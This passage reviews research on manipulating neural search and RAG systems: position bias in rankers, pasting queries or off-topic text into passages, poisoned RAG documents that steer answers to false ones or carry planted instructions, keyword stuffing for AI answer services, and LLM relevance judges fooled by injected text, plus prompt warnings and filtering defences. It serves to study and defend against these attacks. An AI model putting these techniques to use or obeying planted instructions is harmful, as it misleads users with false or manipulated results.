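Being next to the best sentence does seem to matter, as well as position in the document. But the researchers changed only the text, not the attention, so this doesn't show that attention causes the effect. Attention also doesn't explain why relevance should spread forwards. BERT-style encoders let each word draw on later words as well as earlier ones, so a preference for one direction would have to come from training. RankT5-base's results contradict the prediction for copied queries, since it ranked more random passages highly when the query was at the end than when it was at the start.

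The better position for relevant text depends on the measure. Under MonoT5, relevant text moved documents up by an average of 18.1 places when added at the start and 15.9 when added at the end. But judging by the scores, it raised about 72% of documents when added at the start and 83% at the end, if exact ties are rare. Text at the start probably helps weak documents a great deal but pushes the best sentence in good documents further down.

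### One vector for the whole text

Dual encoders pool a text's token representations into a single vector. Some average them, and others use only the representation of the opening marker. Pooling explains why off-topic text does harm, but it doesn't obviously explain why the harm depends on position, because a plain average treats the first and last tokens alike.

In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) inserted "Lorem ipsum" filler at different points in essays, reviews, medical papers and other documents, then measured the cosine similarity between each document's new vector and its original one. The similarities below are for filler that makes up a fifth of the altered text, about the same share as one added sentence in an MS MARCO passage. The models differ in how they represent a word's position.

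| How the model represents position | Filler at the start | Filler at the end |
|---|---|---|
| A learned vector for each position | 0.885 | 0.963 |
| Rotation of each word's vector (RoPE) | 0.819 | 0.968 |
| A penalty on attention to distant words (ALiBi) | 0.981 | 0.999 |

The earlier toy model, which mixes vectors in proportion to word counts, predicts a similarity of 0.970 wherever the filler is placed, if the filler's vector is at right angles to the document's. The first two groups come close to that figure when the filler is at the end. When it is at the start, their similarities match what the toy model would predict if the filler made up 34% and 41% of the text, respectively, instead of 20%. An opening sentence therefore has roughly the weight in these models that the toy model would give to text twice as long.

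When Lee and colleagues shuffled the sentences of each document, whichever sentence came first still tended to have the most influence on the vector, so the effect can't be due only to documents having good opening sentences.

Pooling by the opening marker could favour early words if the marker attends more to them. In *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026) found this in mGTE, which pools this way. They joined three to six Wikipedia articles into one document and varied the order. The document's vector represented the first article best, and the first block of 128 tokens received the most attention. Forcing the marker to attend equally to each block made later articles easier to find. However, the attention pattern only partly matched the bias, and a second encoder, which averages its tokens, also favoured the first article.

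Other comparisons confirm that the pooling method isn't the main cause. MonoT5 and ColBERT don't compress a document into one vector, yet they also penalize off-topic text less when it comes at the end. Parry and co-authors suggest that text at the end affects Contriever less because it is far from the opening marker, but Fayyaz and colleagues list Contriever as a model that averages its tokens. Using a single vector may still make the bias worse. BGE-M3 can produce either one vector for a document or one for each token. On SQuAD, its score dropped by 12% from the earliest answers to the latest when it used a single vector, and by 4% when it used one per token.

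### Text beyond the cut-off

Many rankers can process only a limited amount of text. BERT-base accepts 512 tokens and ignores the rest, so inserting an advertisement or the query beyond that limit does not change a document's score. *Positional Bias in Long-Document Ranking* (2022) introduced MS MARCO FarRelevant, a test collection for this problem in which the relevant passage always lies beyond the first 512 tokens.

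The 512-token limit can't directly explain the injection results on MS MARCO, where a passage of average length is still far below the limit after someone adds a query or a sentence. Lee and colleagues propose that the limit has an indirect effect because developers cut off the ends of long training texts. A model then gets less training on later positions and may learn to give them less weight. The researchers didn't test this by training a model.

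Coelho, Martins and colleagues (2024), in *Dwell in the Beginning*, checked for bias at each stage of training a dual encoder that reads 2,048 tokens. In the first stage, the model learned to fill in missing words, and it did this about equally well throughout a document. The bias appeared in the second stage, when it learned to give similar vectors to two snippets of the same document. The snippets came from random places, so their selection doesn't explain the bias. The researchers suspect that the model adapted to web pages, which often put their main points first. Learning to read long texts evidently didn't create the bias in this model, though truncated texts could still contribute in the later stages.

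### Training data whose answers come early

The third stage, training on MS MARCO's questions and relevant documents, made the bias stronger. In half of those documents, the relevant passage starts at or before character 746. Coelho and colleagues then moved the relevant passage to ten evenly spaced points in the documents for 1,130 queries. Compared with the original documents, the encoder did better when the passage came first and worse when it came anywhere else. RepLLaMA, a dual encoder with seven billion parameters, behaved the same way.

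For whole web documents, some preference for early text may be reasonable. In *Fine-Grained Relevance Annotations for Multi-Task Document Ranking and Question Answering* (2020), annotators marked the relevant snippets in long documents and found more of them near the beginning. The case for this preference is weaker within short passages. Hofstätter, Lipani and colleagues (2021) found in *Mitigating the Position Bias of Transformer Models in Passage Re-Ranking* that answers in MS MARCO's passages also come early. However, MS MARCO's editors chose from a list of about ten passages, which may have favoured those whose answer was quickly visible. When annotators in another study saw one passage at a time, they found answers about equally often in every part of the passage.

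Hofstätter and colleagues cut each passage at a random word and swapped the two parts, which spread the answers evenly across positions in the passages. Three rerankers trained on the original passages, including a BERT cross-encoder and a BERT dual encoder, became much less effective on the swapped ones. Rerankers trained on swapped passages were equally effective on the original and swapped versions. This evidence is the closest to the injection experiments because it uses the same short passages and includes a cross-encoder.

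Yu, Han and Park (2026) tested the effect of training data most directly, in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*. They turned each of eight language models with different designs into four dual encoders, one for each of four training sets. Each set had about 41,000 examples, with answers in the first third of the document, the middle third, the last third or equally in all three. For all eight models, the encoder did best on answers in the part of the document its training had emphasised.

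A Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters scored much higher when the position of the answers matched its training data. On SQuAD answers in the first 100 characters, it scored 0.672 after training on early answers and 0.415 after training on late ones. On answers after the first 500 characters, it scored 0.407 after training on early answers and 0.702 after training on late ones. A model that uses ALiBi and one with no explicit representation of position also learned a strong position bias. ALiBi's good results with filler text therefore don't mean that it protects a model from skewed training data.

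Training on evenly spread answers reduced position sensitivity by 56% to 87% compared with the worst of the skewed sets. Yu and colleagues also compared four pooling methods in one model, and the bias followed the training data with all four. Training data is the best-supported cause of position bias in dual encoders, although the experiment used machine-written questions and didn't include cross-encoders. It also didn't test inserted text, so it is still a guess that balanced training would make a pasted query equally effective everywhere.

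Common benchmarks give developers little reason to remove the bias toward early text. Encoders trained on early answers averaged 0.393 on three BEIR collections, while those with balanced training averaged 0.345. In two of the three collections, most answers appear early.

### What splitting documents changes

Search systems often split long documents into short chunks and compute a separate vector for each. The inserted text's position within its chunk then matters more than its position in the whole document. An advertisement in the middle of a web page may open a chunk, where off-topic text does the most damage, or follow the answer, where it does the least. A manipulator who doesn't know where the system cuts can't reliably choose where in a chunk the text will land. If the system cuts at fixed intervals, adding even 12 words at the top of a page shifts every later boundary.

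Splitting a document can put an off-topic paragraph in its own chunk. A system that returns chunks to the reader or passes them to a language model would then be unlikely to fetch that paragraph for the flea question, and the chunk with the answer would not contain it. The advertisement has to share a chunk with the answer to reach people who ask about fleas.

When a system ranks whole pages by their best chunk, off-topic text in any other chunk has almost no effect on a page's rank. Coelho and colleagues describe this method as a particularly effective way to combine chunk scores. A page could include several paragraphs of advertising and keep its rank because one chunk answers the query without off-topic text.

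Splitting a page into chunks mostly helps a manipulator who pastes in a copy of the query. Suppose someone pastes a 7-word query into an unrelated 580-word page. In the toy model, a single vector for the whole page would have a similarity of 0.01 to the query. If the system splits the page into ten equal chunks, the chunk with the query reaches 0.12. If the query falls in a short leftover chunk at the end of the page, with only 12 other words, that chunk would reach 0.50. The end of a page could therefore be the best place to paste a query, although the end of a passage is usually the worst.

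Some systems use late chunking, which runs the network over the whole document before averaging the token representations within each chunk. Each chunk's vector can then reflect the text around it, so chunks aren't fully isolated from one another. In the joined Wikipedia articles, Schuhmacher and colleagues found that the first article's vector changed least from the one it had on its own. Text inserted at the top of a document might therefore influence chunks that don't contain it, though the researchers didn't test inserted text.

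Reading a document in short pieces also makes some insertions easier to detect. Parry and co-authors trained a classifier to detect promotional language and tested it on documents with an advertisement inserted after the best-matching sentence. For advertisements copied from Wikipedia edits, its accuracy rose from 55% when it read the whole document at once to 94% when it read a few words at a time through a sliding window. For advertisements that GPT-3.5 had fitted to the document, it rose only from 59% to 71%.

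## Do these manipulations survive in a complete search or question-answering system?

Most injection experiments test one stage of a search system in isolation. Tamber and Lin gave each altered passage to the rerankers whether or not BM25 would have retrieved it, so their reranker results apply to passages that have already passed the first stage. Their dual-encoder results apply directly only to systems without a reranker.

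### From the first stage to the reranker

A pasted query helps a passage get past BM25, though one copy may not be enough. In the earlier flea example, one copy of the question gave the motorcycle passage a score of 12.8. About 1,000 passages contain "fleas", and more than 100 of them might score higher, since using the word three times earns 14.3. A second copy raises the motorcycle passage to 17.3. To beat that, a genuine passage without "long" or "live" would have to contain "fleas" eight times. The reranker results for two or three copies should therefore hold fairly well when BM25 chooses the candidates, but those for a single copy may be too high.

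Inserting only the query's keywords should get a passage through BM25 about as easily as inserting the whole query, although most rerankers then rank the passage lower. If the first stage is a dual encoder, a passage with one copy of the query is probably less likely to get through. BGE-large put only 1.4% of random passages with one copy in its top five. However, a first stage only has to place a passage in the top 100 or 1,000, and Tamber and Lin didn't report how often that happened.

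A manipulator's safest starting point is a passage that already ranks fairly well. Pasting the query into it raises its BM25 score, so it stays among the candidates. Tamber and Lin's high success rate for fifth-ranked passages (71.1% with MonoT5-large) is therefore the reranker result most likely to hold in a complete system.

Off-topic text relies on the original passage to get retrieved, and adding it lowers that passage's BM25 score. Suppose again that the scores of BM25's top 100 run evenly from 20 down to 15, and that the vodka line cuts each score by 5%. Passages that originally scored below about 15.8, roughly the last 16, would drop out of the list and never reach the reranker, however well they answer the question. The rank shifts that Parry, MacAvaney and Ganguly measured don't include this loss, because they ranked each altered document among the same 99 others. A first stage that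 fetches 1,000 candidates would probably keep all 16.

### Passages that fool several models

Tamber and Lin also tested the same altered passages on a dual encoder (BGE-large), a cross-encoder (MonoT5-large) and an LLM judge (GPT-4o). They counted a passage as a success only if it ranked first with a ranker or received a grade of 3 from the judge. Many of the passages with copied queries or keywords fooled both rankers, but very few fooled GPT-4o. Passages written by GPT-4o with off-topic sentences inserted often fooled both the judge and at least one ranker.

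The separate success rates put limits on this overlap. When Tamber and Lin put one off-topic sentence at the start of a 100-word generated passage, GPT-4o gave 98.6% of the passages a score of 3, so nearly every passage that either ranker placed first must also have fooled GPT-4o. MonoT5-large ranked 25.2% of the passages first, so at most that share could have fooled all three models. With copied queries, GPT-4o's success rate never exceeded 0.2%, so almost no passage could have fooled all three.

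Altered passages that fool both rankers separately might still fail in a system that combines them. MonoT5-large ranked the altered passages against candidates retrieved by BM25. BGE-large would have retrieved a different set, which might include better answers.

### Combining BM25 with vectors

Many systems use hybrid retrieval, which merges a word-counting ranking with a vector-based one. A common method, reciprocal rank fusion, ignores the original scores and gives each document

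score(d) = Σ 1 / (60 + rank of d in each list)

A document in first place on both lists scores 2/61, or 0.033. One in first place on one list and missing from the other scores half as much, and any document ranked 61st or better on both lists would beat it. Fusion therefore works well against text that exploits only one of the two systems. It works less well against a copied query, which matches the query's words and also moves the document's vector towards the query.

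Sung and colleagues also tested their planted documents, which contain the full query and unrelated instructions, on a hybrid of BM25 and latent semantic analysis. A single planted document reached the top ten for all 300 SciFact queries and for 88.9% of the 323 NFCorpus queries. Planting five made little difference to how often at least one reached the top ten, but it pushed genuine results further down. On SciFact, nDCG@10 fell from 0.465 to 0.328 with one planted document and to 0.183 with five.

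Search results often still included genuine evidence alongside the planted text. With five planted documents, 54.7% of SciFact queries still had a relevant document in the top ten, compared with 66.3% in the clean collection. The share fell to 41.0% when the collection held planted documents for every query at once. The average top ten then contained 6.3 planted documents, more than the five aimed at the query, so text planted for one query also interfered with others.

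Replacing the non-neural vector half of this hybrid with a neural one would probably not have helped much. When tested on its own, BGE-small put planted documents in its top ten at least as often as BM25 did on both collections.

*Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) reports a much better result for hybrid retrieval, but against a different manipulation. Thornton planted pairs of documents in a collection of 67,941 computer security posts, optimising the wording of each pair to move its vectors towards a target query. Vector search alone returned both members of a pair in its top five in 19 of 50 attempts (38%). Adding BM25 scores reduced this to zero at all three weightings tested. When Thornton also optimised for word overlap, between 20% and 44% of attempts succeeded, though on a sample of only 2,000 documents.

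Thornton also added keywords to the planted documents, at between 1% and 15% of the text, but the retriever never fetched both documents in a pair. This doesn't contradict Sung and colleagues, whose planted documents contained the whole query and needed to be fetched only one at a time. Hybrid retrieval also failed to keep planted documents out in Thornton's test on 2,000 Wikipedia articles, where it fetched both documents in all 25 pairs. Thornton still counts the attack's success there as 0% because the documents also appeared for harmless queries and so weren't stealthy, but that wouldn't be a failure for someone who only wants a page to be seen.

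### When a language model writes the answer

In retrieval-augmented generation, a manipulator may want to change the answer as well as the ranking. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, treat these aims separately. The system must first retrieve the planted text for the question, and the text must then lead the language model to a chosen false answer. In their simplest setting, they put the question in front of a false answer of about 30 words written by GPT-4.

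They tested 100 factual questions each from MS MARCO, Natural Questions (NQ) and HotpotQA; the last two collections use Wikipedia text. For each question, they planted five texts, and the dual encoder Contriever fetched five passages for Google's PaLM 2 to read. In the table, the first number is the percentage of planted texts that Contriever fetched, and the second is the percentage of questions for which PaLM 2 gave the chosen false answer.

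| Planted text | NQ | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 100 / 3 | 100 / 6 | 100 / 2 |
| False answer alone | 48 / 69 | 99 / 100 | 36 / 57 |
| Question, then false answer | 96 / 97 | 100 / 99 | 89 / 91 |

Copies of the question were always retrieved but almost never produced the false answer. They still did harm by filling all five places, which left PaLM 2 with no genuine passage to read. Texts containing the false answer succeeded for more than half the questions in every collection even without the question in front, because a short text about the right subject is already close to the question. Adding the question raised the success rate by 28 percentage points on NQ and 34 on MS MARCO, but did not raise it on HotpotQA.

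These results are much higher than Tamber and Lin's for a random passage with one copy of the query, and the false answers explain most of the gap. A false statement about how long fleas live moves the text's vector closer to the flea question, while a passage about motorcycles moves it away. The planted texts were also short, and there were five of them. The choice of encoder seems to matter less here. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's test, copied queries fooled ANCE the least among encoders using an unscaled dot product, but here ANCE still retrieved 91% of the planted texts on MS MARCO.

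The false-answer rates may be slightly too high because Zou and colleagues counted an answer as false if it contained the chosen wrong phrase. When they checked the NQ answers by hand, the rate fell from 97% to 92% for GPT-4 but rose from 97% to 98% for PaLM 2.

### Planted text that doesn't fit the question

In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues tested whether a search system would retrieve planted text unrelated to the query, in this case about 60 words instructing a language model to answer "Yes" to anything. Many earlier studies of such instructions had assumed that the model would read them. Chang and colleagues added one planted text to each of 11 BEIR collections and ran 100 ordinary queries per collection. With GTE-ModernBERT as the dual encoder, the planted text never reached the top five results.

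Copying the query in front of the instructions helped only modestly, getting the text retrieved for about 20% of queries on ArguAna, a collection of arguments. But ArguAna's queries average 193 words and the inserted prefixes seem to have been at most 20 tokens long, so the attack probably copied only a small part of each query. GTE-ModernBERT was also among the encoders least fooled by copied queries in Ben-Tov and Sharif's test, so the gains may not be this modest on other encoders. Still, Tamber and Lin got similar results with random MS MARCO passages, which are about as long as the instructions. With one copy of the query at the start, these passages reached the top five at most 18.4% of the time on the dual encoders.

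The two studies therefore support different conclusions about realistic risk. Harmful text on an unrelated subject will seldom reach a language model by accident, but a short false answer to the question often will. Optimising the wording against the encoder removes much of that difference. With such wording, Chang and colleagues got their instructions retrieved almost every time on most collections, and a single retrieved text was often enough to control the answer.

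Their results also show why some collections are harder to manipulate than others. To reach the top five, a planted text must be more similar to the query than the fifth-best genuine document. On MS MARCO, that document's similarity to the query averaged 0.82 when the optimised text failed and 0.75 when it succeeded. On NFCorpus, the average was about 0.64, and the optimised text never failed. Collection size made no clear difference.

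### Collections with more correct passages

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested the effect of competition by adding correct passages to existing collections. They reran the question-first version of PoisonedRAG with Contriever and GPT-4o-mini, again fetching five passages per question. Each cell gives the percentages of planted texts fetched, false answers and correct answers, in that order.

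| Collection | NQ | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96 / 62 / 27 | 100 / 81 / 13 | 93 / 81 / 6 |
| More correct passages | 48 / 11 / 65 | 50 / 20 / 64 | 57 / 30 / 34 |
| Many more correct passages | 19 / 3 / 89 | 18 / 5 / 88 | 27 / 8 / 68 |

Correct passages weakened the attack at both retrieval and answering. On NQ, the first expansion halved the share of planted texts fetched, but the false-answer rate fell by more than four fifths. Evidently, GPT-4o-mini often answered correctly even when about half of what it read was planted. In the original NQ collection, most questions had only one correct passage in the top five even without an attack, so the planted texts had little competition.

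Tests on the original collections may therefore exaggerate the danger for popular subjects, where thousands of web pages give the same answer. They may be more realistic for a company's internal documents, where a single page often holds the answer. The expanded collections, in turn, favour the defender, because the researchers added correct passages that closely matched the targeted questions.

Even on the original NQ, the false-answer rate was 62%, far below the 97% in Zou and colleagues' study. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to using a different language model, since PaLM 2 was no longer available. Across ten models from 2024 and 2025, the rate ranged from 54% for GPT-4o to 76% for Gemini, so the problem is smaller with newer models but still present.

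Some system designs also made planted text less effective. In conversations, the system rewrote each question using the earlier dialogue before searching, which weakened text written for the original wording. A system that searched only when it judged a search necessary was also more robust, because it read fewer planted passages. Fetching more passages didn't help on the original NQ, where the extra ones were mostly irrelevant.

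### Keyword stuffing and AI answer services

Website owners now edit pages so that AI services will cite them, a practice called generative engine optimisation. In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) compared nine kinds of edit, including keyword stuffing, in which a language model rewrote a page to include more words from the query. For each query, they took Google's top five results, edited one, and had GPT-3.5 write an answer with citations. They measured a page's visibility as its share of the answer's words, with earlier sentences counting for more.

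Keyword stuffing lowered visibility from 19.3 to 17.7, while adding quotations raised it to 27.2. But in a second set of results, which includes the variation between runs, stuffed and unedited pages both scored 19.8. When GPT-3.5 rated how prominent and influential each source was in the answer, stuffed pages scored slightly higher than unedited ones in both sets. The evidence therefore shows that stuffing had little effect on the answer.

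A test on Perplexity, a commercial answer service, gave similarly mixed results. Stuffing lowered the word-based score from 24.1 to 21.9 but raised the rated score from 24.7 to 28.1. The researchers uploaded the pages as files, so Perplexity didn't have to find them.

Neither experiment tested whether keyword stuffing helps a page get retrieved, which was its original purpose. With five sources sharing an answer, a page that enters the top five gains about 19 points of visibility on average. Even if stuffing then lowers its visibility by 1.6 points, the gain is much larger than the loss. Aggarwal and colleagues' results therefore don't show whether keyword stuffing is useless or very useful in a complete system.

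Most later research on such edits also keeps the retrieved pages fixed, so it has the same gap. One exception is *SAGEO Arena* (2026), which runs edited pages through retrieval, reranking and answer writing, and finds that results from simpler benchmarks don't readily carry over. The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) concludes that edits meant to improve a page's place in the answer can make it harder to retrieve. Keyword stuffing could plausibly do the opposite.

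*Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested current services on published web pages. The researchers created 80 fictional brands, each with six product pages that differed only in wording and, very slightly, in price. The most successful edits came from CORE, a method that revises text after seeing how a language model ranks it. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok ranked CORE's page first for 66% to 76% of the brands, compared with 17% by chance. CORE had an advantage with ChatGPT because the researchers had used ChatGPT's rankings to tune it. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the text directly, usually ranked CORE's page last.

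CORE's first-place rate on ChatGPT also depended on the order of the links. It was 73.8% with the links in one order and 93.8% with them reversed. Wording can still influence what a live service recommends, but Kong and colleagues gave the services the pages' addresses and didn't test keyword stuffing, so their results don't show whether a pasted query would help any of these services find a page.

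## Can relevance judges recognise injected text?

A search system could use an LLM judge as a final check on its results. Neural rankers learn to treat matching words as evidence of relevance, and a copied query supplies those words. An LLM judge is prompted to decide whether the passage answers the query. If it follows that instruction, it should reject a passage about motorcycles even when someone has pasted in many copies of a question about fleas.

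Most of the experiments use TREC's 0 to 3 scale, on which a 3 requires a passage "dedicated to the query" with the exact answer, and a 2 allows an answer "hidden amongst extraneous information". A pasted question contains no answer, so it can't justify either grade. A 1 is harder to rule out because it only requires a passage to seem related to the query, and a passage that opens with a question about fleas does seem related to fleas. A judge that follows the scale should therefore not give a 2 or 3 because of an injected query, but it would lower a good answer with an advertisement in it only from a 3 to a 2.

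### Nonsense passages that contain the query

In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2024) tested nine models from Anthropic, Cohere, Meta and OpenAI, each with three prompts. The basic prompt includes the scale and requires only a number. The rationale prompt requires an explanation before the grade. The utility prompt describes someone writing a report, and requires the model to score how well the passage fits the searcher's intent and how trustworthy it is before grading it.

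The researchers first compared the models with TREC's assessors on 4,222 passages from the 2021 and 2022 evaluations. The assessors had given 33% of the passages a grade of 2 or 3. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 gave those grades to 53% and Cohere's Command-R+ to 84%, while GPT-4o was close to the assessors at 32%. The passages that GPT-4 wrongly accepted contained 80% of the query's words on average, compared with 69% for those it rightly rejected. The models seemed to be grading passages higher for containing the query's words.

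To test this, Alaofi and colleagues made a passage of 100 random words for each of the 53 queries from 2021 and inserted the query at a random point. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 graded about 26% of these nonsense passages as perfectly relevant. It made fewer mistakes with the other two prompts, and when the researchers scattered the query's words through the passage.

They repeated the test with real passages that both the assessors and the model had graded as non-relevant. More passages received a grade above 0 than in the nonsense test, but under the basic prompt most received only a 1. A search system had retrieved each passage for its query, so many were probably already close to the subject, and grading them 1 may not be much of an error.

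Adding a claim of relevance worked less well than repeating the query. When the nonsense passages began with a sentence saying that the passage was dedicated to the query and contained the exact answer, every larger model except Command-R+ graded all of them 0.

Agreement with human assessors, the usual test of an LLM judge, only partly predicts how the judge will handle stuffed passages. Across the 27 combinations of model and prompt, the correlation between agreement and average error on these passages was −0.68, so agreement accounts for a little under half of the variation in error.

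### Why GPT-4o did better

Tamber and Lin found almost no such weakness in GPT-4o. It never gave a 3 to a random passage containing the query, whether they inserted one copy at the start, middle or end, or up to three copies at the start. It gave a 3 to only one scrambled passage, which had the query at the end. Keywords were hardly more effective, with three copies at the start of a random passage earning a 2 in 1.0% of cases and never a 3.

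Neither the prompt nor the query's placement explains the gap between GPT-4o's near-zero rate and GPT-4's 26%. Tamber and Lin used the same basic prompt, and GPT-4o's rate was near zero in all three positions. The queries came from different years, but both sets are MS MARCO questions. Passage length may account for a little of the difference, because GPT-4 made more mistakes as the nonsense passages grew longer. The ones that fooled it were 100 words long, while the scrambled passages matched the length of MS MARCO passages, which average 58 words. Fifty-three passages is a small sample, but chance alone would not produce a 26% rate if the true rate were near zero.

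The model version is the best explanation for the difference between the two studies' results. The first study used a GPT-4 from June 2023, and the second used a GPT-4o from August 2024. Alaofi and colleagues also tested a GPT-4o from May 2024 on their own passages and found it highly resistant, particularly to nonsense. They used the same queries, placements and prompts for both models, so their test isolates the effect of the model far better than a comparison between the two studies.

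Size alone doesn't determine resistance to pasted queries. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, gave fewer than 1% of the MS MARCO passages with copied queries or keywords a score of 3. In one odd exception, it gave 22.3% of scrambled passages a score of 2 when the keywords were at the end, but only about 1% when they were at the start or in the middle.

Llama was easier to fool on collections whose queries are claims. On SciFact, with the claim pasted at the start of the passage, it rated 25.3% of random passages and 40.2% of scrambled ones as 2 or 3. The rates were 15.9% and 34.7% on Climate-FEVER and below 4% on the other three BEIR collections. The judge, like the rankers, may treat a pasted claim as evidence for that same claim. Tamber and Lin did not run GPT-4o on these collections, to save money, so its near-zero rates apply only to questions.

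GPT-4o also did worse when the passage was already good. When Tamber and Lin pasted the query at the start of passages it had graded 2, it raised 46.0% of them to a 3 and lowered about 6%. The copied question may make a passage look more dedicated to the query, like an entry in a list of frequently asked questions. A website owner with a decent page could therefore benefit from pasting in the query, even under a judge that rejects the motorcycle passage.

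### Repeating a question and answering it

A good judge should give more credit for an answer in different words than for a copy of the question. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, tested this with four small open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They began with passages that both the assessors and the model had graded as non-relevant, and added one sentence at the start. The sentence was one of these:

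- the query itself, such as "do goldfish grow";
- a sentence that lists the query's words as an example of word grouping, and so says nothing about goldfish;
- an answer that avoids the query's words, in this case that "orange cyprinids" keep increasing in size.

The disguised answers mostly earned a 1 or a 2. On this scale, a 2 is about right for an answer at the top of an otherwise irrelevant passage. The copied query should have earned less, but Google's Gemma gave most of those passages a 3. It therefore scored the question above an answer to it, which is the reverse of what the defence requires. The copied query mostly failed to raise scores from Mistral and Qwen, and Qwen also still gave most passages with the list of words a 0.

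A model's stated probability for its grade won't show whether it has wrongly accepted a passage. On ordinary passages for the 2019 queries, Gemma's average probability for its chosen grade was 0.989 when it wrongly accepted a passage and 0.987 when it correctly accepted one.

Word matching explains less of judges' error on long documents that nobody has manipulated. In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) tested Llama 3.1 on Wikipedia articles that had ranked in the top 100 for a topic but that assessors had judged non-relevant. The model judged about 70% of them relevant, but its relevance probability correlated only weakly with the articles' BM25 scores (0.26 for one set of topics and 0.28 for the other). Saha and colleagues take this as evidence against the earlier finding. It is weak evidence about injection, however, because articles that all rank highly probably differ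 little in how well they match the query. The result does suggest that a small model can accept non-relevant documents for reasons unrelated to copied words.

### Good answers with an unrelated sentence

Off-topic injection exposed the opposite weakness in GPT-4o. For each query, Tamber and Lin added random sentences to a passage with the judge's highest grade, then did the same with passages written by GPT-4o. Each cell gives the percentage of altered passages graded 3, then the percentage graded 2 or 3.

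| Altered passage | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Top passage, one sentence at the start | 53.2 / 97.9 | 22.6 / 59.5 |
| Top passage, one sentence in the middle | 31.7 / 94.6 | 25.1 / 70.8 |
| Top passage, one sentence at the end | 30.6 / 96.1 | 17.6 / 59.8 |
| Top passage, two sentences at the start | 55.7 / 99.0 | 13.2 / 61.6 |
| GPT-4o passage of 50 words, one at the start | 93.0 / 99.6 | 1.0 / 94.6 |
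| GPT-4o passage of 100 words, one at the start | 98.6 / 99.8 | 0.4 / 95.3 |
| GPT-4o passage of 200 words, one at the start | 100.0 / 100.0 | 23.3 / 96.1 |

GPT-4o gave a 2, which the scale allows, to about 45% of the passages with the inserted sentence at the start and 66% of those with it at the end. A 3 is a clear error, and GPT-4o gave one to more than half of the passages with the sentence at the start.

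Llama gave fewer 3s but wasn't a better judge. Adding one sentence at the start lowered about 40% of the passages to a 0 or a 1, even though they still contained the answer.

Most rankers penalise off-topic text least when it comes at the end, but GPT-4o penalised it least when it came first. A sentence at the end may be harder for the model to disregard because it comes just before the prompt's closing instruction, but the researchers didn't test any explanation. GPT-4o also graded passages with two unrelated sentences slightly higher than those with one. The 2.5-point difference on this sample could be chance, but it gives no sign that more unrelated text lowers the grade.

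The results for generated passages need some care because GPT-4o was grading its own writing. It had also been asked to make each passage a perfectly relevant answer, and a complete answer of 200 words may outweigh one stray sentence.

GPT-4o penalized hateful sentences more than random ones of the same length. It gave a 3 to 41.4% of passages with a hateful opening sentence and 63.1% of those with a random one. But 96.0% of the hateful versions still got at least a 2, because the scale has no criterion for harm.

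### Warning the judge in its prompt

The simplest remedy is to add the missing rules to the prompt, and Tamber and Lin added two to GPT-4o's. One required a grade of 0 for any passage with harmful content that is irrelevant to the query. The other ruled out a grade of 3 for any passage containing completely random or unrelated content. The rates below are averages over different positions and numbers of inserted sentences. They again give the share of passages graded 3, then the share graded 2 or 3.

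| Measure | 2019 queries, basic prompt | 2019 queries, with warning | 2020 queries, basic prompt | 2020 queries, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sentences (%) | 42.5 / 96.6 | 9.8 / 89.5 | 42.2 / 95.0 | 11.1 / 90.5 |
| Hateful sentences (%) | 24.0 / 76.9 | 0.9 / 16.9 | 23.7 / 78.4 | 1.2 / 17.3 |
| Average error against human grades | 0.563 | 0.637 | 0.461 | 0.564 |

Passages with random sentences received a 3 about a quarter as often as before, while the share graded at least 2 barely changed. This is roughly consistent with the instructions, which ruled out only a 3 for these passages. A stricter rule applied to hateful sentences, and most passages containing them dropped below 2. GPT-4o can therefore detect most of the inserted text when its prompt mentions the problem, and it is lenient under the basic prompt partly because that prompt does not.

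On ordinary passages, though, the average error rose by 13% for the 2019 queries and 22% for the 2020 queries. This adds about 7 to 10 points of total error across the grades for 100 passages. Tamber and Lin did not establish which passages caused the rise. Many web passages contain stray text that nobody inserted to deceive, such as a menu or the start of another topic, and GPT-4o may have marked passages down for it where the assessors had not.

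*Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026) found that a judge's agreement with human grades depends heavily on how the prompt describes what the searcher wants. A prompt that describes what would count as an answer could help a judge dismiss a question pasted into a document, although the study did not test resistance to injected text.

### Cleaning the passage before grading it

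PromptArmor, a defence against prompt injection, asks a language model to find and delete injected content, then passes on the cleaned text. Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, tested it as a filter for two open models acting as relevance judges, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B. They inserted either the query or an instruction to the judge into passages from the 2022 TREC evaluation, with the inserted text in Arabic, English, Irish, Hebrew, Russian, Swahili, Thai and Vietnamese.

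In this study, a false positive is a relevance judgement higher than the human one for the same passage. The table gives the false-positive rate in percent, with the range across the eight languages.

| Inserted text | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-20B, filtered | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | – | 26 | – |
| Query | 25–31 | 19–21 | 30–38 | 28–30 |
| Instruction | 18–69 | 19–25 | 31–62 | 28–30 |

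Inserting query text raised the false-positive rate in every language, by 3 to 9 points for GPT-OSS and 4 to 12 for Qwen, so the method still works after translation. For GPT-OSS, the increase was larger in Vietnamese than in English. Inserting instructions raised the rate far more in some languages, to 69% for GPT-OSS in English, but slightly lowered GPT-OSS's rate in Swahili and Irish.

The starting rates are uncertain because the paper's text and table disagree. The text gives 19% for GPT-OSS and 23% for Qwen, while the table gives 22% and 26%. The query raises the rate in either case, but the size of the increase depends on which figures are right.

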